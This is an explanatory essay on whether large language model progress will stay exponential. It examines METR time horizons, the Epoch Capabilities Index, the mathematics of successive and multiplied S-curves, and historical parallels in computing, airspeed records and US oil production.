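# Will the exponential progress of large language models continue? S-curves, their sums and their limits

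## What do "exponential" and "S-curve" mean for language models?

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. In 2019 the best models could write a passable paragraph. By 2026 they were completing software tasks that take a professional programmer hours. Many people who follow the field call this progress exponential. They disagree about whether it can continue, and much of the disagreement is about the shape of the curve that progress follows.

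Some forecasters extend the exponential trend. Zorpette wrote in *Large Language Models Are Improving Exponentially* that if the pace continues until 2030, models will complete within hours tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. Sceptics answer that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that start out exponential, then slow and level off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to data from METR, the evaluation organisation whose measurements Zorpette had used, and concluded that the steepest stretch is already over. A third group accepts that every curve flattens but denies that this reveals much about whether progress will continue, because a new method can begin its own S-curve about where the old one ends. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the airspeed record as an example.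 Three or four generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, each improved until it reached its limits and a better one took over. Sceptics can use the same example, since the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

### Two curves that start out alike

A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same factor in every equal period. This growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" means "very fast". Savings at 2% annual interest, for example, grow exponentially but take 35 years to double. The time a quantity takes to double is its doubling time, T. If it starts at y0, it equals y0 × 2^(t/T) after time t.

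Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten, with about half of the total rise in the tenth year. On a chart with a linear scale, the line looks almost flat for six or seven years and then climbs steeply. The growth factor is 2 throughout, so the bend doesn't mark a breakthrough, though it can look like one. A chart that stopped at year five would show a similar bend near its end.

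On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and exponential growth appears as a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is shrinking, and if it bends downward, the doubling time is lengthening, even though the quantity may still grow by more each year than it did the year before.

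The standard S-curve is the logistic curve:

y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start, and t0 is the date of the inflection point, where the curve is steepest and y has reached half of K. (The halfway point is specific to the logistic curve. The Gompertz curve, another common S-shape, is steepest at about 37% of its ceiling.) The quantity grows at the rate r × (1 − y/K). When y is 1% of K, growth is imperceptibly slower, at 99% of its original rate.

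In the table below, all three quantities start just under 1 and begin by doubling every year.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 31 | 30 | 31 |
| 8 | 250 | 200 | 249 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 990 |
| 12 | 4,000 | 800 | 3,846 |
| 15 | 32,000 | 970 | 24,242 |
| 20 | 1,024,000 | 999 | 91,103 |

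At year five, the lower S-curve is only 3% below the exponential, although its inflection point is just five years away. An observer whose measurements were off by a few percent could not tell the three columns apart, let alone estimate a ceiling from them. METR faces this problem with its own data, and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that small changes in the data can lead to wildly different ceilings when a logistic is fitted to only the left side of the curve.

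The table also shows that a much higher ceiling delays the inflection point only a little. While growth is still exponential, each doubling of the ceiling K delays the inflection point by one doubling time. Raising K a hundredfold is fewer than seven doublings, so it adds less than seven years. Growth must level off somewhere, but knowing this is nearly useless without an estimate of K. That estimate can be off by a factor of two and still date the inflection point to within one doubling time.

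### Inputs, capability and effects

People use "exponential AI progress" to describe at least three different things. Inputs are mainly money and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Capability is what the trained model can do when tested. Effects are the changes in the economy once people use the model, such as changes in output, revenue and employment.

These need not grow at the same rate, or even along the same kind of curve. If every tenfold increase in compute adds five points to a test score, and compute grows tenfold each year, the score rises by five points each year. Exponential growth in compute then produces only linear growth in the score. A sceptic looking at the score and an enthusiast looking at the compute would both be describing their charts correctly.

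Growth in spending can be hard to compare with growth in a success rate, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports on the use of coding agents in the company's own research. The median researcher's daily usage in October came to $2,400 at list prices, up 62% in a month. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46%. Spending can keep growing at 62% a month for as long as OpenAI will pay for it, but the success rate can double only once more, to 92%.

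Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially* objects to popular charts that fit an exponential to percentage scores, because the fitted curve soon passes 100%, the maximum score. The objection is sound, but any score with a maximum must also flatten as models approach it. When sceptics point to a plateau on one test, it may mean only that the test has no harder questions left.

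The camps are just as sharply divided over whether to measure AI's capabilities or its effects. Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who regard AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, and quotes an opponent who relies on capability measures. Performance in real work falls between the two. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared benchmark-based projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that models handle much shorter tasks there than the projections imply, and that the gap is widening. If Naam is right, the benchmark curve could remain exponential and still poorly predict when a given job will change.

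Even capability has no single measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tracking perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not capture. Most of the current debate relies on two broader measures.

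### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. In January 2026, version 1.1 of the measure enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, averaging about five years of experience, to work as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI system then attempts each task several times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the chance of success near 100% on short tasks and falling as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This S-shaped curve shows how one model's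 success at one date varies with task length, which is unrelated to whether progress over the years follows an S-curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person; the model is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a newcomer with no background in the project, so an eight-hour horizon does not represent a day's work by an experienced employee. The estimates are also rough. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

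Time horizons also become harder to measure as models improve, because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. By May 2026, METR was calling values above 16 hours unreliable because it lacked hard enough tasks. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement that no computer can score. Horizons from the old and new sets may therefore not be strictly comparable.

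### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which every good model scores near the top. To address this, Epoch combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who took different exams. Models scored on several of the same benchmarks make those benchmarks comparable, and a statistical fit then estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty at once.

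The formula, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is again logistic:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point gain in ECI raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. Between 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and from 25% to 72% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI.

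By the formula, a model family that gained the same number of ECI points every year would trace an S-curve on each benchmark, while its ECI score rose in a straight line. Several benchmarks can therefore flatten while progress remains steady.

A steady rise in the ECI is linear in points but exponential in the odds of success, the ratio of expected successes to failures. Ten points multiply those odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. It makes sense to say that a task-length horizon has doubled, but "twice the ECI" means nothing because the ECI has no true zero. Gregory Lewis, in the essay *General capability* (2026), objects that the size of an ECI point comes from modelling assumptions anyway, much as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. This is a good reason not to read too much into small changes of slope, but the index remains good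 evidence of which model is ahead and reasonable evidence of whether the pace has changed a great deal.

### What would count as "continuing"?

Astral Codex Ten accepts the sceptics' slogan but asks how much longer the exponential growth will last. An answer has to specify a quantity, a rate and a period.

The exponential or S-curve here describes capability, as measured by the time horizon and the ECI. Inputs matter as possible causes of a slowdown. Effects such as revenue are a separate question, because disappointing revenue would not show that models had stopped improving.

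Progress on the time horizon continues at its present rate if the doubling time gets no longer, allowing for the wide error margins. For the ECI, the yearly gain in points must not shrink. Anything less is a slowdown, but slowdowns vary greatly in size. A quantity that doubles every four months grows 512-fold in three years. If the doubling time lengthens to eight months, it grows only 23-fold in that time. Growth is exponential in both cases, so a forecast of "continued exponential growth" would be right in both.

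The answer depends most on the period considered. Zorpette's projection runs to 2030, while limits on chips, power and money may take a decade to slow progress. Over an unlimited period the answer must be no, because the matter and energy within reach are finite. The period must also be long enough to judge the third camp's claim fairly. If progress consists of successive S-curves, the exponential should be judged by their envelope, the overall curve they trace together. Growth could slow for a few months between methods, or speed up for a few months in the middle of one S-curve, without changing the long-term trend.

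## When do many S-curves add up to exponential growth?

Successive S-curves can add up to exponential growth, a straight line, or another S-curve. The result depends on how large each new curve is, how soon it arrives, and whether its gains add to the old ones or multiply them.

### Adding curves

Suppose a new technology appears every two years, and each one follows the same S-curve until it contributes 100 units of output. Total output then rises by 100 every two years. The second technology doubles output, from 100 to 200, but the eleventh raises it from 1,000 to 1,100, an increase of only 10%. Equal S-curves at equal intervals therefore add up to a slightly wavy straight line, however many there are.

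Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, described the history of AI as a sum of this general kind, in which the curves may differ in height and timing:

L(t) = a0 + Σ ai / (1 + exp(−(t − mi)/wi))

a0 is the starting level, ai is the height of curve i, mi is the date of its inflection point, and wi sets how gradually it rises. They fitted the formula to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950. In their fit, the current wave grows fastest around 2024 and fades around 2035 to 2040, unless a fundamental innovation starts another. The number of systems is a poor measure of what they can do, since a minor program counts as much as GPT-4. The fading also follows from the formula, because a finite number of curves can never add up to more than their combined heights, and a fit to past waves includes no future ones.

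For the sum to be exponential, the curves have to get taller by a constant factor. From here on, r stands for the ratio of each ceiling to the one before, T for the time between curves, and g for the growth rate of each curve in its early phase. Let s(t) be an S-curve with a ceiling of 1 and its inflection point at time 0. With ceilings of 1, r, r² and so on, the total is

F(t) = Σ r^i × s(t − iT)

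where i runs over all whole numbers, so that the succession has no first or last curve. After a further T years, every curve has reached the stage at which its predecessor stood before, and it is r times as tall as that predecessor. So

F(t + T) = r × F(t)

The total grows by the same factor r in every period of length T, so its doubling time is T × ln 2 / ln r. If the ceilings quadruple every two years, the total doubles every year. If each ceiling is only 1.5 times the last, doubling takes 3.4 years. The argument works for S-curves of any shape, as long as they all have the same shape. A real succession has a first curve, which changes the total a little in the early years but makes almost no difference once the total is large.

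The sum can grow very smoothly. Suppose a new logistic curve arrives every two years, with a ceiling four times as high as the last, and each curve starts out growing fourfold a year. The total then grows by a factor of 1.99 in one year and 2.01 in the next, a difference too small for any measurement of AI to detect. If each curve instead shot up within weeks, the total would rise in steps, staying flat for nearly two years and then quadrupling. It would still double once a year on average.

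The derivation needs one condition. A logistic curve has no true beginning. Long before its inflection point it is already growing at the rate g from a minute level, so today's total contains a trace of every future curve. Each of those traces is r × exp(−gT) times the trace of the curve before it. They add up to a finite number only if that factor is below 1, which means

(ln r) / T < g

The left side is the growth rate of the envelope, so the envelope cannot grow faster than its components do in their early exponential phase. If the total doubles every year, each new technology must double in less than a year while it is small, or it would never catch up. The only exceptions are technologies that contribute exactly nothing before their invention and then start at a substantial size.

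For S-curves to add up to exponential growth with r = 4, the newest technology must eventually contribute three times as much as all its predecessors combined. That would be hard to believe if each technology worked separately, but it is much easier to believe if new improvements act on top of old ones.

### Multiplying improvements

A second data centre adds its chips to those of the first, while a chip design that runs twice as fast can double the output of both. If every improvement multiplies performance by m, then n improvements multiply it by m^n. In logarithms,

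ln P = ln P0 + n × ln m

where P0 is the performance at the start. Each improvement raises the logarithm by the same amount, ln m, so equal improvements at equal intervals give exponential growth, with a doubling time of T × ln 2 / ln m. An improvement may take effect gradually, along its own S-curve from a factor of 1 to a factor of m, without changing the trend. Nobody has to invent something proportionally bigger each time, because even the same percentage gain is worth more when it applies to a larger total.

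Training compute is the product of the speed of each chip, the number of chips and the length of the training run. Epoch AI estimates that these factors grew 1.41, 1.69 and 1.53 times a year, which multiply to about 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, about 27% of that growth came from faster chips, 41% from more chips and 33% from longer runs. Epoch AI's direct estimate of growth in training compute is somewhat higher, at 4.2 times a year, because the records for many models lack one factor or another. It attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware.

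When one factor of a product reaches its ceiling, growth slows but need not stop. Epoch AI expects that training runs longer than about nine months will not make economic sense, and that runs for frontier models will reach this length around 2027 (90% confidence interval 2025 to 2029). Once runs stop getting longer, the other two factors would multiply compute by 2.4 a year instead of 3.6, and the doubling time would rise from 6.4 months to 9.6. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

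However, a product can grow exponentially only if it has factors that grow exponentially or an endless supply of new factors. If the speed of chips and the number of chips each rose by a fixed amount every year, their product would grow only quadratically.

Better algorithms seem to fit the same scheme. A training method that needs half the compute for the same result has the same effect as doubling the compute. Whether the gains multiply when several such methods are combined is an open question. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this on small language models by removing well-known improvements one at a time and measuring how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same prediction error. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7 times, but the actual combined gain was 7.9 times. Some of the improvements presumably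 fix parts of the same weakness, so the second adds less once the first is in place.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the largest gains depend on how much compute is used. They compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage was about 350 times. So one invention can keep yielding larger gains for years if compute budgets keep growing. Anyone who treats compute and algorithms as independent will overestimate how much progress algorithms would bring without that growth.

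This dependence makes it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. For a series of Transformers that differ only in their exponentially growing training compute, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The extrapolation is also shaky, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training). The researchers originally estimated a total gain of 3,360 times by 2023, but when they varied the gap between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25%, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

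Other improvements add rather than multiply, because each speeds up only one part of a job. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* makes this objection about FlashAttention, which triples the speed of attention, the step in which a model relates the words of a text to one another. Suppose attention takes 30 of every 100 hours of computation. Tripling its speed saves 20 hours, so the whole job runs 1.25 times as fast. Tripling the speed of another 30-hour part saves another 20 hours. The job now takes 60 hours and runs 1.67 times as fast as it did originally, whereas multiplying the two speed-ups would give nine times.

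Different kinds of gain appear to multiply in whole systems. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while compute capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6. The remaining factor of about 1.8 reflects more agent work from each unit of compute.

### Four successions with the same start

In the following cases, performance starts at 1 and the first improvement, in year two, raises it to 4.

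- **(a)** Every two years, another improvement multiplies performance by 4.
- **(b)** Every two years, another improvement adds 3.
- **(c)** Every improvement multiplies performance by 4, but the intervals are 2, 4, 8, 16 years and so on.
- **(d)** Improvements arrive every two years, but they multiply performance by 4, 2, 1.41, 1.19 and so on, each factor being the square root of the last.

| Year | (a) Equal factors | (b) Equal additions | (c) Lengthening intervals | (d) Shrinking factors |
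|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 10 | 16 | 11.3 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 22 | 64 | 15.7 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 46 | 256 | 16.0 |

The cases are identical up to year two, so an observer who had seen only one S-curve give way to the next could not tell which case applied. By year 30, (a) and (d) differ by a factor of about 67 million.

Case (a) doubles every year. Case (b) grows linearly, by an average of 1.5 a year.

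In case (c) fourfold improvements continue forever, but growth is only quadratic because the intervals between them keep doubling. The improvements arrive in years 2, 6, 14 and 30, and on those dates performance equals ((t + 2)/2)². The doubling time averages one year over the first interval, two over the second and four over the third, and it keeps lengthening. If the intervals instead kept halving, from 2 years to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, performance would exceed any finite level before year four.

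Lengthening intervals are a natural result of random search. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) analyses a simple model in which an inventor tries new versions of a component at random and keeps any that costs less. Each success halves the cost on average. But the cheaper the component already is, the less likely a random attempt is to beat it, so each success takes about twice as many attempts as the last. The cost therefore falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, and it falls exponentially over time only if the number of attempts grows exponentially.

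Case (d) levels off at 16 although the improvements never stop. The base-2 logarithms of its gains are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 4, and 2⁴ is 16. Other shrinking gains can produce growth without limit. Factors of 2, 1.5, 1.33 and 1.25 multiply to 5, and if the pattern continues, their product keeps growing linearly. Growth has a ceiling only when the logarithms of all future gains add up to a finite number.

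### A product with a fixed number of components

Ge and colleagues, whose fit to METR's data underlies their doubts about exponential progress, also proved a theorem about products of S-curves. Ge and colleagues take k components with inflection points at equal distances α, where α is at least 2, and multiply them:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Their Theorem 3.1 divides the product's growth into three phases.

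- **Before x = 0,** f(x) lies between one fifth of e^(kx) × exp(−αk(k + 1)/2) and the whole of it. This is exponential growth at the rate k.
- **Between x = jα and x = (j + 1)α,** for each whole number j from 0 to k − 1, f(x) lies between (1/20) × exp(−(α/2)(k − j + 1)(k − j)) and exp(−(α/2)(k − j − 1)(k − j)). Over the whole phase it follows roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
- **After x = kα,** f(x) lies between 1/4 and its ceiling of 1.

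The proof approximates each component as either constant or exponential. A component well past its inflection point is close to 1 and hardly affects the product, while one that has not reached its inflection point is close to a pure exponential, e^(x − iα), with a growth rate of 1. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so the growth rate of the product is roughly the number of components that have not yet saturated.

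If five components would each double in 12 months on their own, together they double in 2.4 months. As they saturate one after another, the doubling time lengthens to 3, 4, 6 and then 12 months, and finally growth stops. Ge and colleagues describe the middle phase as continuing exponential progress with a shrinking base. Strictly speaking, growth is exponential only in the first phase, before any component saturates, because the curve bends downward on a logarithmic scale throughout the middle phase.

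Case (a) also multiplies S-curves, but its growth rate stays constant because the improvements happen one after another. Each has no effect until the previous one is finishing, then raises performance fourfold. In the theorem, all the components grow from the start, so growth is fastest at the beginning and slows permanently as each component saturates. The theorem also has a finite number of components, but making the number infinite would not turn it into case (a), since infinitely many components growing from the start would imply an infinite growth rate.

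The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data is closer to case (a) than their theorem is:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

In this formula, "base" is the ability of a model without training in step-by-step reasoning, "reasoning" is what such training adds, and the constants γ1 and γ2 set their weights. Before the first reasoning models, the bracket equals 1 and has no effect. It then climbs towards a fixed maximum, as a new improvement does in case (a). But with only two components, this curve must level off too. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a plateau unless a significant breakthrough occurs, and that the assumption that the components multiply still needs validation. The theorem therefore correctly describes what happens if breakthroughs stop, but it is not evidence that they will.

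### When the slowest component sets the pace

Components can also be complements, which means that the result needs all of them and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Consider a project that takes 100 hours, of which 90 go into writing code and 10 into deciding what to build. AI halves the coding time every year, while the deciding still takes 10 hours. The project takes 55 hours after one year, 12.8 after five and 10.1 after ten. Its speed relative to the start is

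speed = 10 / (1 + 9 × 2^(−t))

This is exactly a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10 and an inflection point after 3.2 years. The project as a whole follows an S-curve even though the coding keeps improving exponentially. If people also learned to decide 10% faster each year, there would be no ceiling, but growth would eventually slow to 10% a year, with a doubling time of 7.3 years.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls such components weak links. He notes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that economic growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

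A weak link doesn't have to become faster if something faster can replace it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines' productivity in individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. In their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. In the project above, if AI took over nine of the ten hours of deciding, the ceiling would rise from 10 to 100 and a new S-curve could begin. Successive S-curves may therefore come from removing one bottleneck after another.

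McNerney and colleagues reach a similar result for technologies with many interacting parts. In the full version of their model, changing one component also changes the costs of those that depend on it, and the inventor keeps the change only if the combined cost falls. With components of ordinary difficulty, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost if each component affects only itself, but cuts it by only about 20% if each affects three, including itself. If some components are harder to improve than the rest, they come to make up most of the cost and determine how fast the whole technology improves. A single such bottleneck produces long flat stretches with sudden large improvements, but they found steadier progress when several equally slow components shared the cost.

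For AI research, the important pair of components is researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between them, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, neither can replace the other at all, and above 1, more of one can largely make up for less of the other. The estimate is 2.58 if the input is defined as compute in general, and −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, if it is defined as the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. These are too few to show which definition is right, and the two estimates lead to opposite forecasts.

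### Size, spacing and number

The size, spacing and number of future curves are inputs to the formulas and must come from evidence. Spacing has a stronger effect than size. When improvements multiply, halving the time between them doubles the growth rate. Raising each gain from fourfold to eightfold increases the growth rate by only half, and the gains would have to be sixteenfold to double the growth rate.

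S-curves can add up to long-run exponential growth even if they arrive at irregular intervals. The average growth rate over any period is the sum of the logarithms of the gains divided by the length of the period, so the order of the gains does not matter. Suppose fourfold gains occur at random, one every two years on average. The chance that a given five-year span contains none is about 8%, yet over a century the average would probably stay close to one doubling a year. A flat stretch of several years would then be compatible with long-run exponential growth, though it would make a five-year forecast badly wrong.

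Large, rare gains also make an average rate harder to estimate. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023, measured in logarithms, to the change from LSTMs to Transformers. A trend that comes mostly from one invention is a weak basis for estimating how soon the next will arrive. Many small improvements from independent sources would be a better basis.

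Exponential growth needs infinitely many S-curves only if it is to last forever. Doubling every year for ten years takes five curves that each give a fourfold gain, and growth over that decade will have been exponential even if no sixth curve follows. A quantity that doubles every four months needs a fourfold gain every eight months, or fifteen in ten years.

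## Did earlier technologies keep growing by replacing one S-curve with the next?

Some earlier technologies kept growing as one S-curve replaced the next, in computing's case for about a century, while others stalled after a few replacements. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known argument that such replacement is the normal course of technology. He presented it in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, then in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001).

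He uses "paradigm" to mean one approach to a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. A paradigm gives exponential growth until engineers exhaust it, and then another replaces it. His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The chart covers five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, machines built from relays, vacuum-tube computers, computers with separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, describes only the fifth.

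Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the essay. The line therefore bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil fitted it with

log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

where C is calculations per second for $1,000. He explains the upward bend by feedback. Suppose computing power is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers, and computers in turn add to W at a rate proportional to their power. Then W grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, at a rate a, the equation becomes dW/dt = k × e^(at) × W, and the growth rate of W itself rises exponentially. (The solution printed in the essay has an exponent proportional to t², which rises more slowly than that.) The derivation assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount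 of knowledge, however much people already know.

### Is the envelope an S-curve too?

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis accepts that one S-curve can follow another, but expects the overall curve they form to level off too. Modis (2012) gives two examples in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, the waves together traced one large S-curve. Both also had an obvious limit, the number of stable elements and the number of useful routes in Italy, but the equivalent limit for computing is much less obvious.

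Modis also estimates how much growth remains. When a logistic curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which he considers too large to miss. A process that still looks exponential therefore has at least a sevenfold increase ahead of it. To set an upper limit, he argues that nothing seriously affects society until it reaches about a tenth of its final size, just as a seedling can still be eaten by rabbits. From three examples he concludes that the ceiling is at most 14 times the level at which a trend starts to matter.

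The lower limit follows from arithmetic, but the upper one depends on an analogy that fails for computing. Computers already mattered to governments and banks in the 1960s. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil estimates that they had improved several billionfold since he was an undergraduate in that decade.

Kurzweil and Modis also draw opposite conclusions from shorter intervals between S-curves. Kurzweil claims that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade, and takes this as acceleration. In Modis's model, the component S-curves last longest in the middle of the envelope and get shorter towards its end, so faster turnover means that the technology is nearing its limit. He applied this to Microsoft Windows, where the versions after XP had lasted little more than half as long as XP, and inferred that Windows was between 69% and 80% exhausted. This is a weak test because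 Microsoft chooses its own release dates. The intervals alone can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down anyway, because that also depends on the size of each step.

In his reply, Kurzweil limits his law to the capacity and price-performance of information technologies, measured across paradigms. By that standard, Modis's data on population, AIDS deaths and even transistor counts are irrelevant. Kurzweil also dismisses the argument about envelopes as irrelevant, but he grants that physics sets a final limit, trillions of times above the 2012 level. A trillionfold increase is about 40 doublings, or 40 years at one doubling a year. Modis and Kurzweil therefore both expect a ceiling, but they disagree about its height by a factor of at least 70 billion.

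### Computing after transistor scaling slowed

Modis expected the number of transistors per microprocessor to rise at most another eightfold, reaching a ceiling by the late 2020s. Intel's Poulson, the newest processor on his chart, had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023, about 30 times as many, although that count includes its graphics processor.

Kurzweil erred in the other direction. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in late 2022, cost $1,600, or about $950 in 2001 prices. It performs roughly 8 × 10¹³ operations per second at standard precision and eight times as many at low precision, so it falls short of his forecast by a factor of 30 to 240. His formula gives those two speeds for 2016 and 2019, so he was three to seven years early. That is a good forecast over two decades, but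 the error is growing. In his formula, speed per dollar doubles every 11 months by 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the chips used for training get 1.41 times faster each year, which means their speed doubles every two years, without accounting for price.

The growth that did occur came less and less from smaller transistors. Until about 2005, shrinking a transistor also let engineers run it faster without overheating the chip. After that, clock speeds stayed at a few billion cycles per second, and designers turned to many processors working in parallel, and later to circuits built for the matrix multiplications in neural networks. In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that a single Nvidia chip ran AI models about a thousand times faster than one from about ten years earlier. He attributed a factor of 16 to shorter numbers, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing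 and 2 to skipping zeros. On a logarithmic scale, manufacturing accounts for only 13% of the total.

This is a manufacturer's figure for its most favourable kind of work, and programs that can't run in parallel gained far less. Some of these sources of improvement are also nearly exhausted. Nvidia went from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, which can be halved only three more times before they reach a single bit. Still, computing fits the multiplying succession described in the previous section well. Kurzweil was right that something would take over from shrinking transistors, though he expected most of the gains to come from three-dimensional circuits.

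Better software also sped up computing. Kurzweil's reply cites the mathematician Martin Grötschel's example of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms about 43,000. Software doesn't typically improve this much, but transistor counts don't include such gains.

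### Airspeed

Piston-engine propeller planes raised the official airspeed record from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in 1939, doubling it about every eight years. Jet engines then raised the record to 3,530 km/h in 1976, when the American SR-71 spy plane set the mark that still stands. Over those 37 years the record doubled only about every 17 years, roughly half the earlier rate.

Astral Codex Ten argues that the airspeed record stalled for lack of demand, and the rocket-powered X-15 supports this explanation. It reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, twice the speed of the SR-71, but didn't qualify for the official record because a bomber carried it into the air. A faster aircraft was therefore physically possible, though flying faster meant more heat, fuel and danger. Airlines did not want the extra speed and mostly put their money into making flights cheaper.

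However, physics would soon have limited the speed record. If it had kept doubling every 17 years after 1976, it would now be about 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit. Anything faster would tend to leave the atmosphere.

### US oil

In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert forecast when American oil production would peak. He assumed that annual output would follow a bell curve, so cumulative output would follow an S-curve, and that the peak would come when about half the recoverable oil had been extracted. He predicted a peak around 1965 if 150 billion barrels were recoverable, or around 1970 if 200 billion were. Output did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million.

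Hubbert could hardly have dated the peak from the curve alone. Modis found that an exponential fits cumulative US oil production up to 1951 about as well as a logistic does. Hubbert could date the peak because geologists had independently estimated the ceiling. Since cumulative output was growing so fast, an error of 50 billion barrels in their estimate moved the peak by only five years.

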